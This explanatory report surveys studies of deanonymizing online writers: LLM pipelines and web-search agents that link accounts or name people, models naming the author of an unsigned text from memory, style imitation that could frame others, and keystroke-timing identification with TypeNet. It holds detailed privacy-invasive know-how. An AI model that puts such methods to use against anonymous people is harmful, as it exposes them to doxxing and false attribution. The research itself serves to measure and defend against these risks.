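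### Four stages

Lermen and colleagues follow the outline of the Netflix attack but use language models for the steps that once required a table of data. In the first stage, a model reads an account's posts and summarizes what they reveal about the author, such as home town, job, hobbies and opinions.

The second stage turns each summary into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the query's. General-purpose networks produce these embeddings and place texts with similar meanings close together, so the nearest accounts belong to people who seem to lead similar lives, whether or not they write alike. The system keeps the nearest 15 or 100 as a shortlist.

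In the third stage, a language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the query and picks the most likely one. In two of the three large experiments, a stronger model then checks the chosen pair. The fourth stage gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards matches that score below a threshold.

The last two stages are there because embeddings alone are unreliable. In one Reddit experiment, the nearest candidate was the true match in about 60% of cases, while the nearest 15 included it in over 80%. When Lermen and colleagues ranked the queries by similarity to their nearest candidate, those with a true match ranked barely higher than those without one, so an observer who relied on similarity would not know when to abstain from naming a match.

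The confidence score can come directly from the model that checks the pair. In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues used a tournament instead. A model compared proposed matches two at a time and picked the more plausible one, and a program turned the results into ratings, as in chess. A tournament needs a large batch of queries, so it would not help someone looking for a single person.

### Linking professional profiles and old accounts

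In the first large experiment, Lermen and colleagues searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They adapted the Netflix attack by describing each person with 332 possible attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and giving more weight to the rare ones.

Another experiment split each Reddit user's history in two, with a gap of a year between the halves. For 5,000 of the earlier halves, the system searched for the matching later half among 10,000 candidates, 5,000 of which belonged to other people. Here the adapted Netflix attack compared the communities where each account had posted. Every query in both experiments had a match in the pool. The table gives recall at two levels of precision.

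| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit halves, 90% precision | Reddit halves, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and tournament | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

On Hacker News, 45.1% recall at 99% precision means about 445 correct links and four or five wrong ones. Much of that result comes from the model's ability to judge its own matches. The Reddit columns isolate this effect, since the tournament nearly doubled recall at 99% precision by changing only the order of the proposed matches.

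The figures at 99% precision are less stable than those at 90%. The embedding search's 4.4% is 43 accounts, and one mistake among them would have pushed precision below 99%. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% instead of 45.1% for the full system at 99% precision on the same 89,000 accounts. At 90% precision, the two analyses agree to within about a percentage point.

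The comparison with the Netflix attack also favors the new system. The adapted attack correctly matched only one account out of 987, a recall of 0.1%, but it lacked the exact ratings and dates that made the original so effective. Lermen and colleagues did not test any author embedding, such as LUAR, on these accounts. Their experiments therefore show that language models can link accounts from raw text, but not how much better they are than the best earlier methods for comparing text.

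### Linking accounts by taste in films

The third large experiment used almost only film opinions. For each of 9,781 Reddit users, a model read the comments in the main film forum and five smaller ones, and extracted the film titles, apparent ratings and dates. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. The adapted Netflix attack had zero recall at 99% precision.

The average conceals large differences between users, as the next table shows.

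| Films mentioned in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Only about one user in forty had ten or more films in common, and those users probably also write more about each film, which would make them easier to match. Two ratings were often enough to identify someone in the Netflix data because each came with an exact score and date. On Reddit, the model has to estimate the score from the tone of a comment and the date of viewing from the date of posting.

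The tournament does not always improve matching. When Lermen and colleagues used it in the film experiment, recall at 99% precision fell from about 3% to 0.7%. The tournament used a smaller model than the one that had already checked the pairs, so its judgments may have been less accurate than the scores they replaced.

### Larger pools and rarer matches

Recall fell slowly as the Hacker News pool grew. At 90% precision, the full system found 68.3% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. The embedding search alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. To estimate what would happen in larger pools, Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the measured values:

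recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. The line gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million.

Both numbers are extrapolations, and the second is for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any tested. Such a pool would have to include people from many other sites, who might be easier or harder to tell apart than Hacker News members. For the Reddit halves, Lermen and colleagues estimate a recall of about 35% among a million candidates, based on a line through results for only three pool sizes. They call this estimate coarse and warn of large margins of error.

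Lermen and colleagues also calculated the effect of a lower base rate. They added 5,000 Reddit queries that had no match in the pool, measured how often the system guessed anyway, and used the precision formula to calculate recall at other base rates. These calculations leave out the tournament. They report that even if only one query in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision.

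A test of this size cannot support that figure. With so few true matches, the system can reach 90% precision only if it names a match for at most about one in a million of the accounts that have none. A sample of 5,000 cannot distinguish that rate from one in 10,000. If the real rate were one in 10,000, the sample would more likely than not contain no errors, but precision would be about 8%. The experiment shows that the system's most confident guesses are much better than its others, but not whether they are good enough for a search in which almost nobody has a match.

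### Searching the open web

Lermen and colleagues tested full deanonymization with an agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search over many steps. They gave it summaries, again without direct identifiers, of 338 Hacker News accounts whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the others.

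Each profile cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each correct name. Lermen and colleagues argue that the low cost is the main change, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues but would need hours. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block such use, because each step resembles ordinary summarizing or searching. They suggest that websites limit bulk access to posts.

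The agent did less well on two smaller groups of Reddit users. Of 25 people who posted in academic communities, it named 13 correctly and five incorrectly. Of 36 who had asked for career advice, it named nine correctly and one incorrectly. Many of the career posts were about general software topics and didn't mention an employer or a project.

All these people had made their identities public. The participants in Anthropic Interviewer had not. In December 2025 Anthropic, an AI company, published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 scientists, after redacting identifying details. Several groups have since identified some of the participants:

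- Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works.
- Lermen and colleagues judged that their agent had identified nine of 33 scientists, and that two more of its guesses were wrong.
- *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* also reports six identifications, which may or may not be the same as Li's.
- Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

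The first two rates are higher partly because those researchers selected scientists who had described their research. None of the groups had an answer key, so they judged the matches by hand. The true number of identifiable participants could be higher or lower than their counts.

### Objections to the results

Lermen and colleagues accept the objection that most of the test users were unusually open about themselves, which probably raises recall. Besides the argument about wrong guesses described earlier, they reply that their methods worked in several different settings. This second reply is weaker than it sounds, because most of the settings favour people who write a lot, and recall varied widely from one setting to another.

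Wen and Li's work suggests that people who have been open about themselves in public are much easier to identify. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so they knew whom each interview described. The best five of the 15 model configurations they tested identified 47 to 48% of these people. In the real interviews, Wen and Li could verify matches for only 3.4%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some correct matches in the real interviews may be impossible to verify. But the real participants had not introduced themselves to the public, and many had presumably left little for a search to find.

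The same experiment gives some evidence that a model's stated confidence indicates whether its guess is correct. For six of the configurations, 89 to 97% of the guesses labelled as highly confident were correct, compared with 18 to 45% of all guesses. For another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 44% of the guesses marked "high" were correct, against 97% of those marked "very high", so a confidence threshold that works for one model can fail for another. The people in this experiment were also open about themselves, so it is unclear whether false matches would be as rare among people who are trying to hide.

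A second objection is that the halves of a split account resemble each other more than real second accounts do. Lermen and colleagues reply that the one-year gap resembles abandoning an account and opening a new one. That comparison is fair for people who simply start again, but poor for someone who keeps a second account to hide part of their life. If heron_41 never mentioned joinery or the dog, the summaries of the two accounts might have nothing distinctive in common. None of the large experiments included pairs of accounts whose owners were trying to keep them apart.

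The models' training data might also have included the test accounts, and the models might have memorized who owned them. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They also point out that more reasoning effort improved results. On the Hacker News task, it raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, but made no real difference at 90% precision. Memorization alone would not explain this improvement, but reasoning could also help a model use what it has memorized.

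Wen and Li measured the role of memory more directly by turning off web search. Three models still correctly named between 15 and 28% of the people in the artificial interviews, while a fourth, older model named 2.8%. Memory therefore matters for naming people with public profiles. It may matter less for connecting two obscure accounts from summaries without usernames, but none of these studies tested that separately. Whether a model relies on memory may make little difference to the person concerned, since, as Lermen and colleagues argue, a model that remembers a site's posts is still a threat to the people who wrote them.

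### Content and style as evidence

These experiments mainly measure how much people disclose about themselves, rather than how recognizable their writing is. Lermen and colleagues state that content is their primary evidence. A summary can mention a striking habit of style, but a list of details such as someone's trade, town and dog breed preserves almost nothing of their punctuation or function words.

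Whether a match is based on content or style affects what it means and how it can go wrong. Content can link accounts even if their owner writes formally on one and carelessly on the other, but it fails if one account reveals nothing about its owner. It may also confuse two people with similar details, such as two joiners from the same town. Stylometry can link accounts that discuss entirely different subjects, but it needs enough text and may confuse two people who learned to write in similar circumstances.

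Content can identify someone even without a full text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, received varying amounts of information about 34 recent computational linguistics papers. It named one of a paper's authors in 12% of cases from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Style can explain only part of the last increase, because a full paper also contains more subject matter than its abstract.

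*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes SALA, a method that adds measurements of style to a language model's judgment. SALA measures features such as the number of different words, sentence length and punctuation, and has the model describe the tone and general style. The model then receives the measurements for an unsigned news article and for a known author, and judges whether they match. Zhang and Zhang used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

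In the easier test, half the articles were by target authors and half were by other people. With one target author and 500 samples of that person's work, SALA had an F1 score of 0.827. The model scored 0.681 when it judged style without the measurements, and a comparison of general-purpose embeddings scored 0.500, no better than guessing. SALA's score fell to 0.595 with three target authors and 0.363 with ten. When Zhang and Zhang gave the model only one kind of measurement, simple word statistics worked best for a single author, at 0.728.

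In the harder test, SALA first had to find candidate authors. A web search for 20 possible authors included the right one only 1.2% of the time, while a search of a database that Zhang and Zhang had prepared included the right one 78.1% of the time. Even with the database, SALA ranked the right author first for only 7.8% of articles and in the top three for 15.6%.

These results show that explicit counts can help a model that is poor at judging style by itself, but the findings do not transfer easily to pseudonymous accounts. Journalists sign their articles and can leave hundreds of samples, and editors make their writing more uniform, while most throwaway accounts contain only a few short posts. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. The next section covers how well current models can name the author of a single text.

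An independent study, *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (September 2026), comes closer to ordinary account linking. Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's provider could link conversations, sent through a service that hides the user's identity, to older ones from named accounts. The test was open-set because some users had no older conversations. The researchers compared embeddings of the conversations without summarizing them first.

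The system correctly linked at least one conversation for about 50 to 75% of a group of programmers and up to about 10% of a larger group of general users, at a threshold where it wrongly accepted up to 10% of users without a match. The figure for programmers is rough because only about 30 of them had older conversations to match. The figure for general users would be of little practical use by itself, because if half of them had a match, the system would wrongly accept about as many people as it correctly identified.

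Pham and colleagues also rewrote the conversations to disguise the users' writing style, but this barely reduced the number of users they could link. That fits the view that linking depends mostly on content, although a user counted as identified if even one conversation was linked to them. Character n-grams, which capture both spelling habits and subject matter, sometimes worked as well as embeddings on the general users.

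In preliminary trials, Pham and colleagues used language models to re-rank the likely matches and found no improvement, whereas the reasoning stage in Lermen and colleagues' method doubled recall at 90% precision on Hacker News. The amount of text may explain the difference. A typical conversation in Pham and colleagues' data contained about 50 words by the user, mostly questions and instructions, while a summary of a forum account can be based on years of comments.

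## Naming the author of a single text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model released that month, and asked who wrote them. The model named Piper. Piper had not given it a list of candidates or a writing sample for comparison, and nearly all the methods described so far need one or the other. Piper got the same answer on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's API, so the model probably did not take the name from Piper's account details.

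The draft was the opening of a column, and Piper has published many columns. Piper's article about the tests, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* in The Argument, also reports harder cases. Claude named Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It also identified Piper as the author of a fantasy novel, but only with about 500 words of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each attributed the 125-word draft to a different well-known blogger, but ChatGPT did identify Piper as the author of the film review and the essay.

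### What the model has to go on

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, where articles usually carry a byline and forum comments carry a username. Learning which writing habits and subjects go with which name helps the model predict this text. These associations are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When someone asks who wrote an unsigned passage, the model can produce the name that fits best without looking anything up. The candidates are in effect everyone whose writing the model learned from, and outsiders cannot inspect that list.

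Some of this knowledge consists of ordinary facts. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* tested the model on unpublished texts by the study's author, Järviniemi, a Finnish mathematician who posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. If a text suggests a Finn with those interests, there are few candidates. Style seems to matter too. The model recognized Järviniemi from part of an English essay in 6 of 12 attempts. Without the last sentence, which was oddly phrased but added little about the subject, it failed in all 12.

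When a model names the wrong person, that person can still belong to the author's circle. From two short messages, Opus 4.7 named Järviniemi in 12 of 30 attempts, got only the first name wrong in one, and named another Finnish LessWrong writer in the other 17. When Piper tried the chat messages of a friend with little public writing, the model failed to name the friend but guessed two other members of the same chat group, one of them Piper. Wyss and Overdorf's program, described earlier, made similar mistakes when the true author was not among its candidates.

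### Replications and failures

Other writers soon repeated the test. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 recognized from her unpublished fiction. It needed 1,441 words of a romance novel begun almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a newer science fiction novel, about ten times as much as Piper's column had required. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the test also worked on part of a 2019 book by its writer Tom Chivers, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have memorized the book.

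Stevens (2026) reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 could reliably identify even a very minor blogger, although the same model said it knew nothing about Stevens when asked by name. In a follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens found that Anthropic's next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never guessed correctly. Readers of the post disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability or the model had partly lost it. One reader had seen Opus 4.8 succeed on one text and fail on another.

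These trials don't show how often a model can name an author, because most of the testers had written a lot in public and each used only a few passages. The model may also guess the same few people often, in which case it will sometimes be right about them without recognizing their writing. When Järviniemi gave it a single sentence with almost no information and insisted on an answer, it most often named one famous blogger. One reader of Piper's article suspected that the model had learned that Piper plays this guessing game, which would make Piper a good guess whatever the text.

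### A test on 18,677 texts

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested far more authors. The researchers gave each model one text at a time, without web access, tools, candidate names or writing samples, and asked it to name the author, list its evidence and state its confidence. They queried the models through programming interfaces because, in an early run, a coding tool had passed the user's e-mail address to the model, which cited it as evidence.

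In two of the six collections, the reviewers' names had never been public. The larger one holds 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers are anonymous to the authors they judge. Only one team member, who had been a program co-chair of the conference, handled these reviews. The smaller collection holds 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The other four collections contain texts that appeared online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each model named the right author, or the right username on Reddit. For research papers, naming any co-author counted as correct.

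| Collection | Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
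| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did best in every collection. On Reddit it named almost twice as many authors as Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting, but that probably explains little of the gap, since in a separate test, raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting barely improved its results.

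DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did poorly throughout. It was the only model in the test that anyone can download and run privately. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) also found that open models attribute texts badly when they receive only the candidates' names, and do better with writing samples or descriptions of each author's style. For now, naming an author from memory seems to work well only with closed models, whose owners can see the requests and block them. (How often they do so is a matter for a later section.)

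Two of the percentages depend on how Desai and colleagues counted. For the ICML reviews, they accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Fable 5.2's score would be 50.2% if they had required an exact match. The models named the human reviewer for 1 to 4% of the 770 public reviews that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, labelled as AI-written. Among the other public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers overall and 78% for journals in the Nature family, which use many prominent experts.

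A list of candidates makes the task much easier. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, except those who opt out. When Desai and colleagues added the 3,672 published names to the prompt, Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The list contained the true reviewer for only 84% of the sample, so the model was right for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was listed.

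### Active and inactive Reddit users

On Reddit, accuracy depended strongly on how active the account had been. The next table shows the number of posts and comments in the same community between June 2025 and May 2026, the last year of Fable 5.2's training data.

| Posts and comments in that community | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
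| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% | 10.2% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% | 19.4% |

The 2.1% for inactive accounts represents a single correct answer. Accuracy also varied between communities. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of the comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where users ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums.

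The overall figure of 31% is too high for Reddit as a whole, because every comment in the test had at least 200 words and the 32 communities were likely to contain many long posts. Very active users also supplied more of the comments. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that well-known writers are at risk of being identified but ordinary people are not. Fame does make writers easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, and of 4% of stories by writers without a profile there. But the Reddit users in the bottom row of the table are ordinary people who have written hundreds of comments in one place. Mills's argument holds up better for people who post only occasionally.

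### Clues in the text

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group has only about 30 stories, and some of the difference may come from better-known authors publishing longer pieces.

Academics often reveal their identity by citing their own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews that contained such a citation and 17% of those that did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one, so most of the correct answers came from other clues.

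A model might also name an author from knowing who works on a topic. In the test on 34 research papers described in the previous section, Opus 5.5 did better with the full text than with the abstract or keywords. The topic alone is little help in identifying a peer reviewer. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Many specialists could have reviewed a given paper, but the review shows what its writer noticed, objected to and knew, and how they phrased it.

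The test does not separate those opinions from style. On the ICML reviews, the model's explanations for correct answers tended to mention technical reasoning or earlier research, while those for wrong answers more often mentioned the layout of the review form, presumably because the model had found no better evidence.

It is also unclear how far a model's explanation describes what led to its answer. Piper found many of the explanations absurd and suspected that the models made them up afterwards. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon check 5,414 factual claims from such explanations against web searches, and it rated 96% of them as supported. Both observations can be right, because a claim about an author can be true without having influenced the model's choice of name.

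### Familiarity and reasoning effort

A model's familiarity with a writer predicts whether it will identify their texts. Researchers can't search the training data of closed models, so Desai and colleagues gave the model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

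The familiarity rating predicted identification better than outside measures of exposure did. In random pairs of one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher number of recent posts about 78% of the time. For ICML reviewers, the number of papers and citations hardly predicted recognition. How often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a public collection of web text was a somewhat better predictor, but still a weak one.

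Users with low ratings can still be identified. On Reddit, Gemini 4 Argon identified the user behind only 6% of the comments by people it rated below 1.5, but there were so many of these people that they accounted for 70 of its 126 correct answers. Stevens's experience with Opus 4.7 was similar. A model can apparently match a writing style to a name even if it can't provide any information about the person when given the name.

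More reasoning helps most with writers the model knows slightly. Desai and colleagues varied how much models reasoned before answering, using 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Fable 5.2 was around 90% accurate at every reasoning setting for accounts it rated very familiar. For the 19 accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. It named none of the accounts it did not know until the highest setting, where it named 8%.

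Nineteen accounts are too few for a precise estimate, but the other models showed the same pattern. Reasoning helps models recall obscure facts in a similar way. Most of Fable 5.2's improvement came at the highest setting, but the main test used the setting below it, so the 31% on Reddit may understate what the model can do.

### How often confident answers are right

For a single unsigned text, Fable 5.2's stated confidence helps show whether to believe its answer. Across the four public collections, 27% of its answers were right and 73% were wrong. It stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Accepting only those answers would give a correct name for about 22% of the texts and a wrong name for about 3%.

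The same threshold works much less well for other models. Among answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more, 76% of Opus 5.5's were right, compared with 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's and 7% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but only 5% of its answers were right. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of all its answers.

About one in eight of the names the strongest model gave at the 25% threshold was wrong, so Desai and colleagues' conclusion that its confident answers are almost always right is too generous at that threshold. Precision would also change with the mix of texts (see the discussion of base rates). These collections include many authors whom the model knew well. A batch of posts from throwaway accounts would include few such authors, so wrong names would probably make up a larger share of the confident answers.

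If a model gives the same answer each time it is asked, that is some evidence that the answer is correct, but weaker evidence than the model's stated confidence. When Fable 5.2 judged the Reddit comments five times, its overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, but many of its wrong answers did. It gave the same name all five times for 404 comments, and that name was right for 310 of them (77%).

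### Could the models have memorized the texts?

A model can name a text's author from memory alone if its training data included the text with the author's name. The ICML reviews largely rule out memorization because nobody had published who wrote them, yet Fable 5.2 named more than half of the reviewers.

The recent public texts, all published after the release of Opus 5.5, provide a second check. Opus 5.5 still identified who wrote 17% of the Reddit comments and 35% of the papers. The check is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the collection ended. Its main training data stops in June 2026, but companies continue to train models on other material after that date.

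The models have memorized information about the writers. The reviewers had signed many papers, and some had posted on blogs and forums, so a model could learn their interests, opinions and phrasing. The reviews date from 2020, but the models were also trained on what the same people published in the six years since. An anonymous text can therefore become easier to attribute long after its author has posted it. Deleting old posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Having an AI rewrite a text lowered the accuracy of attribution, but not to zero.

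The ICML result is harder to apply to other kinds of writing. Reviewers belong to a small profession, publish under their real names and write reviews on the same subjects as their papers. A model that recognizes a machine learning review has already ruled out nearly everyone. It has much less evidence for identifying someone who writes about an illness under one name and publishes nothing else on the subject.

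### Imitating a recognized user

A model that can recognize a writer can sometimes also write like them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the name of the community, but no writing samples, and had it write two comments in the style of each account. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the imitations.

The model attributed at least one imitation to the intended user for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it had both claimed to know and recognized from real comments. It did so for only 4% of the accounts that it claimed to know but had not recognized, and for none of the 149 that it neither claimed to know nor recognized. The knowledge that allows recognition therefore seems detailed enough to produce new text in a user's style.

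Since Opus 5.5 judged its own imitations, the experiment doesn't show that they would fool a person or another model. But it means someone could use a model to write a post that the same model would attribute to an innocent user. A model's attribution is therefore weaker evidence if anyone had a reason to frame the person named.

### From a username to a link between accounts

A model that names the author of a text can link accounts in two ways. For example, given a long post by heron_41, it might answer "quietmill", the same person's other account, which links the two directly. Or it might give the owner's real name, which deanonymizes heron_41. If it then gives the same name for a post by quietmill, that links the two accounts indirectly.

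The Reddit experiment measured neither of these. The correct answer was always the account that had posted the comment, and most of the accounts had been active in the same community during the previous year. For a post by heron_41, the correct answer would have been "heron_41", which an observer trying to link the account already knows. Desai and colleagues would have counted "quietmill" as an error. The 69% for active users therefore measures how often a model recognizes a familiar account in its usual setting.

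No test of a model naming authors from memory is comparable to Lermen and colleagues' matching of LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. The pool of authors the model could name is unknown, so a failure can mean either that the writing on the two accounts differs or that the model never learned about the second account. Earlier studies of style suggest that accuracy would fall when people change platform and subject. The ICML reviews show that a model can still recognize some authors when they switch from signed papers to anonymous reviews, but the subject stays the same.

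Indirect links can also be false because models that don't recognize a writer tend to name someone better known from the same circle. A model could therefore attribute the texts of two strangers in the same small community to that community's most prolific member, and an observer who trusted the answers would conclude that all three were the same person.

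## Recognising people by typing rhythm and pointer movement

Someone who changes subject and style between two accounts may still type in much the same way on both. Keystroke dynamics measures typing rhythm by timing when a person presses and releases each key. Unlike writing style, typing rhythm doesn't appear in the finished post, so an observer needs a recording of the typing itself.

### From key presses to a distance

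Dwell time is how long a person holds a key down. Flight time is the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. It is negative when a fast typist presses the second key before releasing the first.

Many studies add other intervals. *Keystroke Dynamics for User Identification* (Sharma, Jureček and Stamp, 2023) also uses the time between two presses, between two releases, and from the first press to the second release. These contain no new information, since each is a sum of dwell and flight times. The time between two presses, for example, is the first key's dwell time plus the flight time.

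Suppose a site has recorded quietmill, heron_41 and a stranger typing the word "the". The table shows when each key went down and came up, in milliseconds after the first press.

| Account | t | h | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| quietmill | 0–95 | 140–230 | 260–340 |
| heron_41 | 0–102 | 150–234 | 272–355 |
| Stranger | 0–70 | 180–255 | 245–325 |

Subtraction turns these times into features. Quietmill held "t" for 95 milliseconds and pressed "h" 45 milliseconds after releasing it (140 − 95).

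| Feature | quietmill | heron_41 | Stranger | quietmill–heron_41 difference | quietmill–stranger difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell, t | 95 | 102 | 70 | 7 | 25 |
| Flight, t to h | 45 | 48 | 110 | 3 | 65 |
| Dwell, h | 90 | 84 | 75 | 6 | 15 |
| Flight, h to e | 30 | 38 | −10 | 8 | 40 |
| Dwell, e | 80 | 83 | 80 | 3 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | | **27** | **145** |

The sum of the differences is the Manhattan distance, and by this measure heron_41 is much closer to quietmill than the stranger is. Flight times usually vary more than dwell times, so they can dominate the sum. The scaled Manhattan distance corrects this by dividing each difference by the feature's usual variation, much as Burrows's Delta does for common words. If dwell times usually vary by 10 milliseconds and flight times by 40, the distances become 1.9 for heron_41 and 6.6 for the stranger. But one short word is far too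 little evidence for a match, because many people type "the" at about this speed.

### Fixed text and free text

In a fixed-text test, everyone types the same characters, such as a password, so each keystroke timing in one sample corresponds to one in another. In a free-text test, people type whatever they like. *Keystroke Dynamics*, a 2023 survey by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues, describes the security uses of both. A site can check the rhythm of a password at login, or keep checking free text to detect whether someone else has taken over the keyboard.

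Forum posts are free text, which is harder to match because the time a key takes depends on the keys around it, and two posts may have few pairs of keys in common. *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1997 experiment by Monrose and Rubin in which accuracy fell from 90% with fixed text to 23% with free text.

Gunetti and Picardi got the error rate down to about 7% in 2005 by comparing how long people took to type the letter sequences that two samples shared. But they needed 700 to 900 keystrokes per sample and up to 14 samples per person, which is more typing than most throwaway accounts contain.

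### TypeNet

TypeNet is a neural network that turns a short stretch of typing into an embedding. Its training data came from an online typing test run by Aalto University in Finland, in which 168,000 people produced 136 million keystrokes on desktop and laptop keyboards. Each person memorized 15 English sentences of at most 70 characters, one at a time, and typed each as quickly and accurately as possible. A similar test on phones supplied 63 million keystrokes from 60,000 people.

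For each keystroke, TypeNet receives the dwell time, the flight time, the intervals between presses and between releases, and a code for the key. It reads the keystrokes in order, updating an internal summary after each one, and produces a list of 128 numbers. The later and more accurate version, by Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021), learned from sets of three samples. Two of them, A and P, come from the same person, and the third, N, comes from someone else. Training reduces

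loss = max{0, d²(A, P) − d²(A, N) + 1.5}

where d is the distance between two embeddings. If the squared distances are 0.4 and 1.2, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero once the stranger's squared distance exceeds the other by at least 1.5, after which training turns to harder cases.

Acien and colleagues trained the desktop network on 68,000 people and tested it on other people. With five known samples per person and 50 keystrokes per sample, the network had an equal error rate of 2.2%. A separate network for phones had an equal error rate of 9.2%. The 2020 version, which learned from pairs of samples instead of sets of three, had an equal error rate of 4.8% on desktops.

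The next table shows how the equal error rate depends on the length and number of samples.

| Keystrokes per sample | Desktop, 1 known sample | Desktop, 10 known samples | Phone, 1 known sample | Phone, 10 known samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.6% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| 70 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 1.2% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| 150 | 4.1% | 1.2% | 10.7% | 6.3% |

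Accuracy seems to stop improving at about 70 to 100 keystrokes, but the sentences had at most 70 characters, so most samples contained few keystrokes beyond that. The table therefore doesn't show whether a longer post would be easier to match. It does show that matching is much more accurate with several samples than with one, as with writing style.

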